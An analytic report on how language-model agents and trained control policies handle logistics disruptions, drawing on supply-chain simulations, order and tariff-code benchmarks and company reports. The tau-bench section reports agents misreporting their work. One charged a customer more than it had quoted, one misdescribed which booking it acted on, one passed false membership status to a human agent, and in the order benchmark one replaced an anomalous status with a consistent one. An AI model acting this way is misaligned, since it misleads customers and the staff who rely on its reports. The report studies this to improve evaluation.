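Suppose the retailer orders 8 units in one run and 12 in another. In the second run, the wholesaler has less stock left and has seen a larger order, and both may lead it to order more. The distributor then reacts to the wholesaler's order. Because goods take time to arrive, an agent may order again before its first correction has had any effect.

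The variance of orders has two parts, one due to differences in demand and one due to differences in the agents' decisions when demand is the same:

total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance of orders within a demand pattern

In an invented example, a factory orders 10 units on average when demand is low and 20 when it is high, and both are equally likely. The demand-driven part of the variance in orders is 25. If orders also vary between runs with the same demand, with a standard deviation of 4, the decision-driven part is 16 and the total is 41. Sharing data on customer demand mainly reduces the demand-driven part and does not stop an agent from giving different answers to the same question.

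The researchers held customer demand at 4 units in every week of every run to isolate the variation in orders caused by the agents' decisions. Orders still varied, especially at the upper stages of the supply chain and in later weeks. The agents can therefore create large swings in orders even when nothing outside the supply chain has changed.

The costs varied a great deal too. The table covers 30 runs for each model with the normal demand pattern and no added safeguards.

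| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |

For GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick 17B, the worst run cost more than twice the average. A company that got a low cost from one run of either model would know little about what the next run would cost.

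### Voting, budget caps and further training

A standard way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most common answer. The researchers tried this with Qwen-3 4B, using 10 and then 100 answers for each order. Orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Voting works well when answers scatter randomly around a good one. The researchers say it fails here because the models lack a stable ordering policy, overreacting to unfilled orders and overlooking goods already on the way. If a model orders 8 units in half of its answers and 20 in the other half, even a vote over 100 answers may produce 8 in one run and 20 in the next. The difference then grows along the supply chain.

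Giving each agent a fixed budget worked better. It prevented an agent that had run out of stock from placing a huge order, and it cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick 17B. The paper reports the saving for Qwen-3 4B as 3% in one place and 22% in another. With the 22% figure, it also reports that the highest cost fell by 45% and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average.

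In the comparison that showed a 22% saving, the researchers set the limit at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. An importer does not know what its total demand will be in the months after a new tariff. A limit set too high prevents few bad orders, and one set too low stops the agent from stocking up before a strike even when it should.

Further training of Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning had the largest effect. The model played many simulated games, and training made it more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower later costs than comparable decisions in other games. Average cost over 30 test runs fell from 1,585 to 952, the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353, and the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 13%. Demand in the training games varied randomly around a fixed average, without the lasting jump used in the test. The improvement therefore carried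 over to a new demand pattern, though a simple one.

During this training, all four positions used the same model, which was updated using results from every stage of the chain. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. This would be a serious obstacle in freight, where carriers, forwarders and importers are separate companies with reasons to keep their costs private.

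Giving the agents more information had mixed effects. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick 17B and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. But the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its ups and downs than with current demand alone. Even an accurate long record of past conditions may therefore distract a language-model agent.

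### Agents against student teams

The same study provides good evidence that agents can outdo people at repeated ordering. The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 students in 12 classes at Georgia Tech, who had played the game in teams under the same conditions. Without safeguards or shared data, Qwen-3 4B's costs were on average 77% lower than the student teams', and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. With shared data and budget caps, three models had costs 50% to 80% lower than the students'. Older models did much worse, and without help their costs were roughly twice the students'.

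The savings for Qwen-3 4B and GPT-5 mini imply that the average student team spent between about 5,900 and 6,900. The worst of Qwen-3 4B's 30 runs cost less than half as much, so even a company that cared only about avoiding bad outcomes could reasonably prefer it to a typical student team. The same argument does not work for GPT-5 mini, because its worst run cost 8,644, more than the average student team spent.

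Students are not professional planners, though the paper cites earlier research in which the two groups performed comparably in this game. A bigger limitation is that demand rises only once in the game, and no supplier fails or port closes. The Beer Game has also been a standard teaching exercise for decades, so the models' training text probably includes discussions of how to play it well. *STOCKTAKE* has more varied disruptions, but it compares its models only with computer policies, so it cannot show whether people would have done better on the same seeds.

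### Control policies trained on disruptions

Control policies trained by the same process can also give very different results. In *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, Li, Cheng and Han (2026) trained policies to order from a cheap supplier that delivers after four periods and an expensive one that delivers at once. One version of the task has steady supply, and the other adds lasting disruptions to supply and demand. The level of risk varies between training episodes, and the policy cannot observe it.

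The researchers trained five policies with each of nine existing methods, using a different random seed for each policy. On the disrupted task, four of the five policies trained with PPO, a widely used method, ended with costs between 70 and 76, while the fifth ended with a cost of about 67,000. The researchers class a cost above 1,010 as a collapse. Across all nine methods, 12 of 45 policies collapsed when supply was steady, and 24 of 45 collapsed when it was disrupted.

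Maggiar and colleagues found runaway ordering in policies whose training data contained no earthquake. Li and colleagues included disruptions in training, but many policies still collapsed, so adding disruptions to a simulator is not enough to make a policy safe.

Li and colleagues propose a method that simulates the long-run cost of each possible order and uses the results to guide training. On the disrupted task, all five policies trained from scratch this way ended with costs between about 70 and 75. This is encouraging, but if one policy in five still failed, five successes in a row would happen about a third of the time. When applied to partly trained policies, the method gave lower final costs than the existing method in 35 of the 36 cases where the existing method had ended in collapse, and brought 29 of them below the threshold. In the remaining case, it lowered the partly trained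 policy's cost from about 7,760 to 5,360, while continuing with the existing method lowered it to 1,180.

Other policies keep learning during a disruption. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a simulated used-car dealer that decides how many cars to order each period and what price to offer each customer. A forwarder makes similar decisions when it reserves ship space in advance and then quotes prices for individual shipments. The table gives average total profit, in millions of dollars, over roughly 2,550 periods and 30 seeds.

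| Disruption | Neither decision learned | Only pricing learned | Only ordering learned | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 648.3 | 526.8 | 672.8 |
| Demand only | 517.2 | 667.2 | 522.9 | 677.1 |
| Supply only | 469.5 | 628.2 | 480.1 | 609.2 |
| Demand and supply together | 467.3 | 608.7 | 480.0 | 664.7 |

Most of the gain came from learning to set prices, which the dealer can adjust with every customer. Also learning how to order added 9.2% when demand and supply shocks occurred together, and 11.8% in a separate test with a prolonged shock. When only supply was disrupted, learning pricing alone did better, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the two results.

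The dealer's policies had thousands of periods to learn. A three-day port strike gives a forwarder far less experience, and each mistake made while learning would affect a real customer. Cho and colleagues' results therefore support continued learning more strongly for long or recurring disruptions than for brief ones.

### Many agents and the same carriers

Ezaki and colleagues ran their simulated freight market for 30 days, so they could also follow what happened after the first day, when most of the OpenAI-based shippers rushed to one carrier. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with space left. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices the next day.

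These rules gradually spread the loads out. In one run, the favourite carrier's price reached the maximum by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers moved to other carriers, including new ones without customer ratings. The crowding also raised the average price by about 80% over the month.

Using models from different companies did not clearly help. With the same set of carriers, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all favoured the same carrier on the first day, so a mixed group still crowded onto it. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining space helped because they could avoid a full carrier before it turned them away. The share of recent first choices going to the top three carriers fell from 46% to 29%, and the shippers' average gain per load, after prices and delay costs, roughly doubled.

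All fifty shippers used almost the same instructions, so real companies' agents would probably crowd together less. The simulated market also had steady demand and, on average, 30% more capacity than it needed, whereas a port strike removes capacity just as many shippers start looking for it. The researchers expect information about free space to help more when capacity is tight, but they did not test this.

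## Tests on orders, shipping documents and tariff codes

Booking errors arise in clerical work, such as looking up orders, copying details between documents and assigning customs codes. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work, using records with reference answers. The scores depend heavily on whether the model has written instructions and whether researchers check only the result or also how the model reached it.

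### Order records with and without an SOP

*SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested models on a simulated database of online orders. One customer order can lead to several fulfilment orders, and each of those to several warehouse orders for picking, packing and dispatch. The agent gets a question about an order and tools that can look up records but not change them.

The standard operating procedure (SOP) for these questions is based on experts' experience with order problems. The agent should list all the fulfilment and warehouse orders, then look up the status of each fulfilment order. If one was cancelled, it looks up who cancelled it and why, and if one has an error, it looks up the reason. It then checks the status and error messages of every warehouse order. One customer order in the test has five fulfilment orders, three of them cancelled, and 11 warehouse orders. Following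 the SOP for this order takes 34 tool calls: one to list the orders, five to check the fulfilment orders' statuses, six to look up the cancellations and 22 to check the warehouse orders.

To produce the reference answers, a script followed the SOP and stored everything it found. Language models then wrote questions that require this information. Guan and colleagues compared what each agent retrieved with what the script had found. The table shows the share of questions that some of the models answered correctly, including when they used SupChain-ReAct, the researchers' proposed method for working without an SOP.

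| Model | No SOP | With SOP | SupChain-ReAct, no SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 46.9% | 86.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | 35.7% | 84.7% | Not reported |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.6% | 39.8% | 75.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 26.5% | 34.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 16.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2% | 37.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.1% | 28.6% | 33.7% |

The percentages fit a set of 98 questions, so the SOP raised GPT-5 from 35 correct answers to 83, while Claude 4 Opus gained only eight. Guan and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models often stopped partway through the SOP.

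On questions that took more than 25 steps, GPT-5 scored 14.3% without the SOP and 88.6% with it. With the SOP, it scored about the same on questions of fewer than 15 steps (86.4%). If every call had the same independent risk of error, it should have scored lower on the longer questions. The researchers trace most of its errors on longer questions to details that it retrieved and then dropped, which fits this pattern.

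The scoring may exaggerate how badly agents do without an SOP. Such an agent has no instruction to check every warehouse order, so it can lose marks for skipping a lookup that the script happened to make. But the results were nearly the same when a language model judged the final answers, so the skipped lookups probably don't explain most of the gap.

The low scores without an SOP suggest that an agent may also do poorly on exceptions that a forwarder's own SOPs do not cover. This evidence is indirect because the orders in the test were not a new kind, and the researchers withheld a procedure that already existed. With a new kind of exception, nobody may have worked out the right steps yet. The agent might also follow an SOP written for a different problem, which the test did not cover.

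The results for SupChain-ReAct are more encouraging. The method runs the agent five times, alternating between written reasoning and tool calls in each run, and takes the most common final answer. Voting accounts for little of the gain, since a single run of Claude 4 Opus, limited to ten rounds of reasoning and action, scored 70.4%. With the SOP but without SupChain-ReAct, the same model scored 42.9%, even though it had five attempts and only one had to succeed. Some models can therefore work out a usable procedure themselves, at least on familiar kinds of order. GPT-5 mini with the SOP still had the highest score overall.

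Some of the errors would be especially harmful in handling exceptions. Claude 4 Sonnet often replaced an anomalous status with a standard one. One question concerned a fulfilment order that was cancelled even though its three warehouse orders were in transit or delivered. In one run, the tool reported that the first warehouse order was in transit, but the model listed it as cancelled. This made the record look more consistent than it was, so a person reading the answer would have had less reason to investigate.

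All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Assigning tariff codes

The duty on a product depends on its code in the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first six digits are the same everywhere, but countries can add more, and US codes have ten in total.

For *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) collected 18,731 US customs rulings on the correct tariff codes for particular products. They trained one of Meta's Llama models on most of the rulings and held back 200 at random for testing. For *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) used 632 products from a large online shopping platform, with the sellers' own messy descriptions.

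| System | Test | First six digits right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 200 rulings | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama model trained on rulings | 200 rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with product images, no tools | 632 products | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 agent with product images and web search | 632 products | 62.4% | 46.8% |

Training and web search both helped mainly with the last four digits. On the first six, the trained model beat GPT-5 by only four rulings out of 200. But when the first six were right, it got the rest right 70% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-5. In the product test, the agent scored 75% with web search and 49% without tools. The last four digits are specific to the US, so a model needs either past US examples or access to the US tariff schedule to get them right.

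The cases in the rulings test are probably harder than everyday ones, because importers ask for rulings when a code is unclear. But a language model wrote the product descriptions after reading each ruling and its code, so they may contain hints that a shipper's own description would not.

Real descriptions often leave out information. In the product test, one agent running on GPT-5 got all ten digits right for 42.7% of products from the text alone and 46.8% when it also had the product image, which can show a material the seller did not mention. Images made little difference when the same agent ran on Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o.

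Yang and colleagues also gave three agents the written rules that human experts use to choose codes. Accuracy fell by three points for one agent, rose by less than two for another, and stayed the same for the third. The SOP for order records helped GPT-5 far more, perhaps because it specifies which tool to call next, while tariff rules require judgement about the product. For example, *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error on plastic filament for 3D printers. The rules classify the filament by its form, but the system chose the code for the raw plastic.

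### How reliable the reference codes are

Yang and colleagues put human experts' accuracy at 95%, about twice the best agent's. But experts also wrote the reference codes, and Zhang and colleagues dispute many of those codes. Zhang's team built a system that runs a language model through six fixed stages, including searching for candidate codes, loading the relevant legal notes and ranking the candidates. In May 2026, using Qwen3.6-plus, the system matched the first six digits of the reference code for 64.2% of the same products, and its top three suggestions included the reference code for 78.3%.

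They then reviewed all 226 products for which their system's code differed from the reference code. A language model assessed each case against the tariff rules, and a human expert confirmed or overruled its assessment.

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rules favour the system's code | 96 |
| Rules favour the reference code | 34 |
| Experts could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| Faulty description or reference code | 13 |

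If the 96 and the 13 do not count as errors, the system's accuracy rises to 81.5%. The paper gives about 85.8%, which does not follow from its own counts. Zhang and colleagues call the review preliminary, and they were checking their own system. They did not review the products where the system and the reference code agreed, though both could be wrong. Even so, if professionals can reasonably disagree about so many codes, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how many shipments would be charged the wrong duty.

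### When the tariff schedule changes

A limited search found no test that changes the tariff schedule after a model is trained and then measures how well the model adapts. Yuvraj and Devarakonda split their rulings at random, so training and test cases come from the same period. They note that chapters 98 and 99 of the US schedule contain temporary and special provisions that change often, but they do not report accuracy on those chapters separately.

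Some systems have a way to take in a new tariff schedule. Zhang and colleagues keep the tariff and its notes in a searchable index and update the affected parts when the Chinese government revises the tariff, typically once a year. They describe this process but do not test it. A company could update the index and still get old codes if the model ranks a familiar heading above a new one.

*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on cargo descriptions from a container terminal. Without further training, the best model got 31.45% of six-digit codes right, and the models often produced codes that do not exist. The remedy includes software that blocks any digit that cannot lead to a code on the official list, so the model always gives a real code, though it may be the wrong one. This safeguard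 could cause trouble after the codes are revised.

The same software blocks correct answers if its list of codes is out of date. The 2022 edition of the HS added heading 85.24 for flat panel displays. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed a display for a Xiaomi phone, their expert favoured the new heading over the reference code, which treated the display as a phone part. Software with a list from before 2022 could not have given that answer, however good the model was.

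### Right results from faulty procedures

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run in which an agent reaches the right end state but breaks the procedure. The paper studies this on τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle airline bookings and retail orders for a simulated customer. Success on τ-bench depends largely on whether the final database matches the expected one.

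Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full record of each run and check six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data as the tools gave them.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The stricter score multiplies the benchmark's own result by 1 for each condition met and by 0 for each one violated, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

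| Model | Airline, benchmark score | Airline, stricter score | Retail, benchmark score | Retail, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the kind of task. The models' ranking also changed, with Mistral-Large-3 beating Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail on the benchmark's own score but doing worse on the stricter one.

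The researchers read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the marks for each agent. They could not find violations that GPT-5 had missed this way, including in its own runs. The stricter score counts a small misstatement of policy the same as an unauthorized charge, so the percentages do not measure how much customers would have been harmed.

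Some of the violations were serious. Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's consent and charged $209. Another customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. It picked a booking from Newark to Orlando, described it as the Philadelphia flight and transferred the customer to a person. τ-bench counted the Kimi-K2-Thinking conversation as a success because the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged.

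GPT-5 also passed false information to a human agent. A customer claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member. Its summary for the human agent still called her a Gold member. A forwarder's staff could likewise start work on an escalated shipment with false information that the AI agent appeared to have verified.

### A booking to the wrong port

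Another corrupt success involved changing a destination from LaGuardia to JFK, also in New York, which the airline's policy did not allow. A similar mistake can happen in shipping when a city has two ports. Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example sells chairs to an importer in a city with an East Port and a West Port. The importer's warehouse is beside East Port and the letter of instruction names that port, but the agent enters West Port in the booking. The carrier serves both ports and confirms the request.

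| Check | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Every required field is filled in | No |
| The port is on the list of valid ports | No, because West Port exists |
| The carrier serves the port and has space | No |
| The booking and the sales contract name the same city | No |
| The weight matches the packing list | No |
| The port matches the letter of instruction exactly | Yes, unless the letter names only the city or repeats the error |
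| Trucking from the port costs no more than the quote allows | Only if the extra distance costs enough |
| The port matches the importer's earlier shipments | Yes, if they went through East Port |
| The customer confirms the port by name | Yes, if the customer reads it carefully |

Checks for missing fields, valid ports and free space show only that the carrier can carry out the booking. To find out whether the customer wanted that booking, the agent needs to compare it with an independent statement of what the customer asked for, in this case the letter.

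Comparing the port with earlier shipments is less reliable during a disruption. If dockworkers at East Port go on strike, the importer may switch to West Port. The check would then flag the correct bookings and pass any that still named East Port by mistake.

A test of the agent could also miss the error if the expected result is a confirmed booking to the right city, because a booking to the wrong port would pass. This differs from corrupt success as Cao and colleagues define it, because the end state is wrong and the test is too coarse to show it. If the expected result specifies East Port, the test catches the error but still cannot distinguish an agent that read the letter from one that guessed correctly.

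Suppose an agent always enters East Port without reading the port in the letter, and East Port is correct for 90 of every 100 containers. The agent scores 90% on a test that checks for the exact port, but all 90 successes are corrupt if the standard operating procedure requires it to check the letter. If a strike then leads importers to send half their containers through West Port, the agent's accuracy falls to 50%. The change doesn't affect an agent that copies the port from the letter.

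## What companies report from agents in use

Nearly all the public evidence on how agents perform with real cargo and paying customers comes from companies that run or sell them, and those companies choose which figures to publish. C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, has published the most. It also has a strong reason to publish flattering figures, because FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* credits the company's use of AI with helping its share price almost triple in a little over two years.

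### Agents that chase, quote and book freight

In January 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) described two agents for less-than-truckload freight, where one truck carries goods from up to 20 shippers. When a truck misses a pickup, one agent phones the carrier to find out what happened and the other decides what to do next. The company also runs the whole transport operation for some customers, as a fourth-party logistics provider, and Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world's first AI tech* (2026) carries its June announcement about them. An October 2026 press release, which The Business Times published unedited, describes the company's agents for ocean freight, air freight and customs.

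project44 (2026) sells an agent for containers that carriers roll at transshipment ports. Chain, an American start-up that FreightWaves profiles, sells one that books trucks for freight brokers. The results in the table are the companies' own.

| Agent's task | What people still do | Reported result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C.H. Robinson: investigate missed pickups and choose the next step | Not stated | 95% of checks automated, 42% fewer wasted return trips | Dates of the comparison, share of wrong decisions |
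| C.H. Robinson: run shipments for fourth-party customers | "Strategic priorities"; nothing on the other 8% of shipments | 92% of shipments handled "autonomously" | Definition of "autonomously", earlier rate, error rate |
| C.H. Robinson: quote ocean and air freight | Not stated | Over 80,000 quotes, each in two to three minutes | Share of quotes that were wrong |
| project44: detect rolled containers, contact carriers and gather later sailings | Choose and book the new sailing | Under five minutes instead of hours | False alarms, missed cases |
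| Chain: negotiate and book routine truckloads within price limits | Unusual or valuable loads, and prices outside the limits | Target of 20% to 40% of routine loads | Results against the target, error rate |

None of the five accounts separates calm weeks from disrupted ones.

Missed pickups are exceptions, but they are so common that C.H. Robinson must have many past cases. The goods may not have been ready, the truck may have been stuck in traffic, or the carrier may have collected the goods without the confirmation getting through. When staff could not find out what had happened, they used to order another truck, which often arrived when the goods were still not ready or already gone. Getting an answer from the carrier first could therefore prevent many wasted trips, so the 42% fall is believable. However, it is weak evidence of how the agents would handle an unfamiliar problem.

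The 92% figure is harder to interpret. C.H. Robinson says it includes exceptions, but doesn't say how many or what kind. In the earlier example, exceptions rose from 2% of shipments to 30% during a port strike. An agent that passed every exception to a person would still handle 98% of shipments before the strike and 70% during it, so it could have a high average without handling any exceptions. Jordan Kass, who runs the division, says the system will fix problems before any person notices them, but people may then also fail to notice a bad fix.

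C.H. Robinson gives a baseline for quotes, which used to take a day for air freight and two to three days for ocean freight. Its agents also use more than old lane prices. One works out which of Shanghai's two ports a shipper means, and another checks terminals' websites daily for fee changes. The daily checks should help when a fee changes, but the company has not published how often the quoted price matched the eventual cost.

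C.H. Robinson's booking and customs agents are at an earlier stage. Over about ten years, older methods automated only about 5% of ocean and air booking requests, largely because the requests come from customers' many suppliers. The company started using the new booking agents in China in August 2026 and says it still has steps to automate. In customs work, agents sort documents and extract data, which has cut the time spent by 23%. Customs brokers still do the critical validation and compliance checks.

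In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) published a comparison of truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026. When AI handled orders and appointments, shipments got to market 11% faster on average and on-time pickups were 7% better. But the company reports only an association, and the AI may have received easier loads.

Suppose 90% of simple loads and 70% of difficult ones are picked up on time, whether the AI or a person arranges them. If 80% of the AI's loads are simple, its on-time rate is 86%. If only half of the loads that people arrange are simple, their rate is 80%. The AI's rate is then 7.5% higher only because more of its loads are simple.

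project44 makes the most direct claim about disruptions. Its agent contacts many carriers at once, so the company says it will not slow down during a port strike. That is plausible for sending questions, but carriers still have to answer them, and every rolled container still needs a decision from an analyst. project44 also says the agent spots the risk of a roll up to 35 hours before the carrier's status update. This is a maximum, so the usual head start could be much shorter. The company launched the agent in March 2026, well after the US port strike, and its announcement has no results from any strike.

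Chain's agent collects offers from carriers, checks their credentials and negotiates within limits that the broker sets. Kevin Coomes, an executive at Chain, asks whether an employee who now handles 100 loads a day could handle 150 if the agent took 20% to 40% of them. At 40%, the employee would still have 90 loads to arrange. At 20%, the employee would have 120, more than the 100 handled now, and they would tend to be the difficult ones.

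A price limit also makes the agent less useful in a disruption. Suppose a broker lets the agent pay up to $2,400 for a load that normally costs $2,000. If a port strike pushes the going rate to $2,800, the agent has to hand every such load to a person when staff are busiest. The limit protects the broker from overpaying, but it would not stop the agent from sending a truck to the wrong warehouse at a normal price.

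Flexport, a freight forwarder, is unusual in publishing an error rate. *Flexport Debuts AI Tool to Streamline Tariff Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the company's claim that it cut errors to 0.2% of US customs filings after testing an auditing agent on its own past entries. Flexport estimates that this rate is ten times better than any other broker's, which would put its best rival at about 2%. If the error count also came from the auditing agent, the 0.2% excludes any mistakes the agent cannot detect.

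The figure is far better than any agent's score in the tariff-coding tests, probably largely because a broker files many entries for products it has already classified.

### The end of the parcel exemption

People often cite the end of duty-free entry for parcels worth up to $800 as an example of AI failing when tariffs change. A post on the site of BVL, a German logistics association, claims that AI models trained on years of tariff data "failed to foresee this overnight regulatory shift", so people had to work out the response. The post names no company or model and gives no figures.

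The exemption had already ended for Chinese goods in May 2025, and the president signed the order ending it for other countries weeks before it took effect, so the change was not really overnight. A customs agent also only needs to apply a rule once it takes effect, not foresee it. The post ends by promoting a product from the tracking company Roambee that scores each lane's risk from more than a decade of past shipments, but those scores would not have predicted the rule change either.

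UPS provides the best data on how well software coped. The first two rows of the table give figures from its chief executive, Carol Tomé, as reported by Supply Chain Dive (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages to clear each day | 13,000 | 112,000 |
| Share cleared without manual work | 21% | 90% |
| Packages cleared without manual work | 2,730 | 100,800 |
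| Packages that needed a person | 10,270 | 11,200 |

The number of packages rose more than eightfold, while the number that had to be cleared by hand rose by only 9%. At the March rate of manual clearance, UPS would have had about 88,000 packages a day to clear by hand. This is strong evidence that some automated systems kept working under the new rule.

It is weaker evidence that UPS's software got better at handling any one kind of package, because the mix of packages changed too. The March packages owed duty even while the exemption applied, whereas many of the later ones were low-value parcels that the exemption used to cover. The overall rate would be the same if UPS still cleared only 21% of the original 13,000 without manual work but cleared 99% of the other 99,000.

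AI may not deserve all the credit either. In PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026), Tomé also said that UPS upgraded its shipping systems to collect the extra data that customs required. UPS (2025) credits its staff along with AI.

The remaining packages caused serious trouble. Hurt's *How tariffs have made clearing goods for customs a headache for UPS* describes a Kentucky maker of archery equipment who had paid the tariffs in advance. UPS asked him for a form about the aluminium in his goods, which he says he completed immediately. It then told him it was destroying three of his four packages, worth about $6,000. UPS told Hurt that many packages lacked information that customs required, and that it disposes of a package only if it cannot clear the package and the customer does not respond to three attempts to contact them.

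Al Jazeera's *UPS stumbles into holiday season amid shifting trade rules* (2025) describes a Japanese tea seller that lost about 150 kg of matcha worth $13,000. Another customer disputed UPS's account of its attempts to reach him. He said UPS had contacted him only once and that he had replied immediately.

Matthew Wasserbach, a customs broker in New York, told Al Jazeera that UPS lacked the capacity to clear the packages and that he was not seeing these problems with FedEx or DHL. His firm helps people whose packages are stuck, so the cases he sees may not be representative. US customs said it had no processing delays of its own, according to SupplyChainBrain's *End of De Minimis Strains Delivery Companies, But CBP Says It's Coping*. If so, the bottleneck was with the carriers or the information senders supplied.

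No one in these accounts blames an AI agent. UPS's software may have correctly identified the packages it could not clear, and the company may have lacked the staff to sort them out. Only slightly more packages needed a person in September than in March, so each case probably took longer under the new rules. Some days may also have been much worse than the monthly figure shows.

A package can clear customs without manual work and still be charged the wrong duty. In *Vintage PC parts are getting hit with huge tariffs*, Jacobs describes a $355 parcel of old computer parts from Germany on which UPS, acting as customs broker, charged $684 in tariffs. The seller had supplied a code for computer parts, but the charge reflected a classification tied to industrial materials. The buyer got the charge reduced only after a long appeal. Jacobs calls the process largely automated but does not attribute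 the mistake to an AI agent.

UPS now says its AI customs system clears 97% of shipments on the first day, according to The Next Web's *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network*. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier 90%, because it can include packages that cleared with a person's help.

### The search for a documented failure

A limited search, which covered tariffs much better than strikes, found no case in which a company or an investigator blamed a deployed logistics agent for losses during a tariff change or a port strike. That is only weak evidence that agents coped well, because companies have little reason to publicise such failures, and a customer with a missing package usually cannot tell whether software or a person made the decision.

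The clearest failure a company has admitted happened in more ordinary conditions. Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical goods, has an internal chatbot that answers questions from its logistics coordinators. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that the first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. Mercury disconnected the chatbot from its wider data and rebuilt the source material from verified current documents. Medow says the chatbot is now more reliable but gives no error rate for either version.

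Mercury's failure is a form of concept shift, because the answer to the same question had changed while the old answer was still on file. More past data made the chatbot worse. A forwarder's agent could make the same mistake after a tariff change if last month's rate sheet were still in its folder. Mercury's solution works only if someone keeps removing outdated documents.

### How widely companies use agents

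Surveys differ widely on AI use in logistics, partly because they ask about different things. McKinsey's *Creating value from AI and digital capabilities in logistics operations* found that nearly 90% of shippers had adopted at least one AI use in transport, which can include ordinary forecasting. MH&L's *42% of Logistics Leaders Still Holding Back on Agentic AI* reports that in a November 2025 survey by the software company ORTEC, 42% of organisations were not yet exploring agents and only a small minority had a pilot or live system. ORTEC presented the survey to more than 2,000 executives, but not all of them answered.

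Manhattan Associates, which also sells software in this market, ran a larger survey of 1,450 senior supply chain decision-makers, according to Chain Store Age. It found that 37% had deeply integrated AI into their transport management systems and 61% expected fully autonomous agents within five years.

In a 2026 survey of 30 leading logistics companies by the consulting firm BCG, 97% called AI a strategic priority, but only 13%, or about four companies, said it was having a measurable financial impact. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the share among all such companies could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. BCG, which advises companies on AI projects, attributes the limited impact to how companies deploy AI, not to the technology.

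These figures measure adoption, expectations and financial impact, and a company could do well on all three with agents that work only in weeks without disruptions.

### Why firms keep agents on repeatable freight

Companies may limit their agents partly because the agents handle exceptions poorly. Chris Burchett of the software company Blue Yonder told TechTarget that agents are limited in conditions their developers did not program them to handle. Medow does not expect to let AI manage a delayed flight from Boston to London on its own, because someone may have to find another carrier, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and warn the recipient. Coomes says that Chain's customers generally want people involved with dangerous goods and valuable freight.

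But companies might keep people in charge of such cases even if agents handled them well, because a mistake with dangerous goods costs far more than one with a routine load, and suppliers can face penalties for late deliveries. David Vallejo of SAP told TechTarget that the technology is probably more mature than customers' willingness to trust it. SAP sells the technology, but his explanation is also consistent with companies keeping people in charge of these cases.

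Vendors also disagree about whether agents cope with new conditions. Steve Beda of the freight-audit company Trax, in Trax Tech's *When AI Can't Cut It*, says that AI does well when the past is a good guide and less well with "new variables". In the article's hypothetical example, importers stock up before a tariff and then have time to use slower trains. A model might treat the fall in truck use as a fall in demand. But at a September 2025 freight conference, Jason Traff of the software company Shipwell stressed that adapting to new variables is one of agents' strengths, according to Johnson.

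Beda and Traff may both be right about different software, though neither offered test results. Beda was describing models trained on historical data, while Traff was contrasting agents with automation that recognises patterns and applies complex rules.

The evidence could also mean that agents are most useful in a disruption because disruptions create more routine work than people can do. C.H. Robinson says its missed-pickup agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at the same time. Another of its agents collected 318,000 tracking updates from one type of phone call in September 2025, more than 10,000 a day. After a port strike, a forwarder may need to ask about thousands of containers at once, and most of the questions will be the same.

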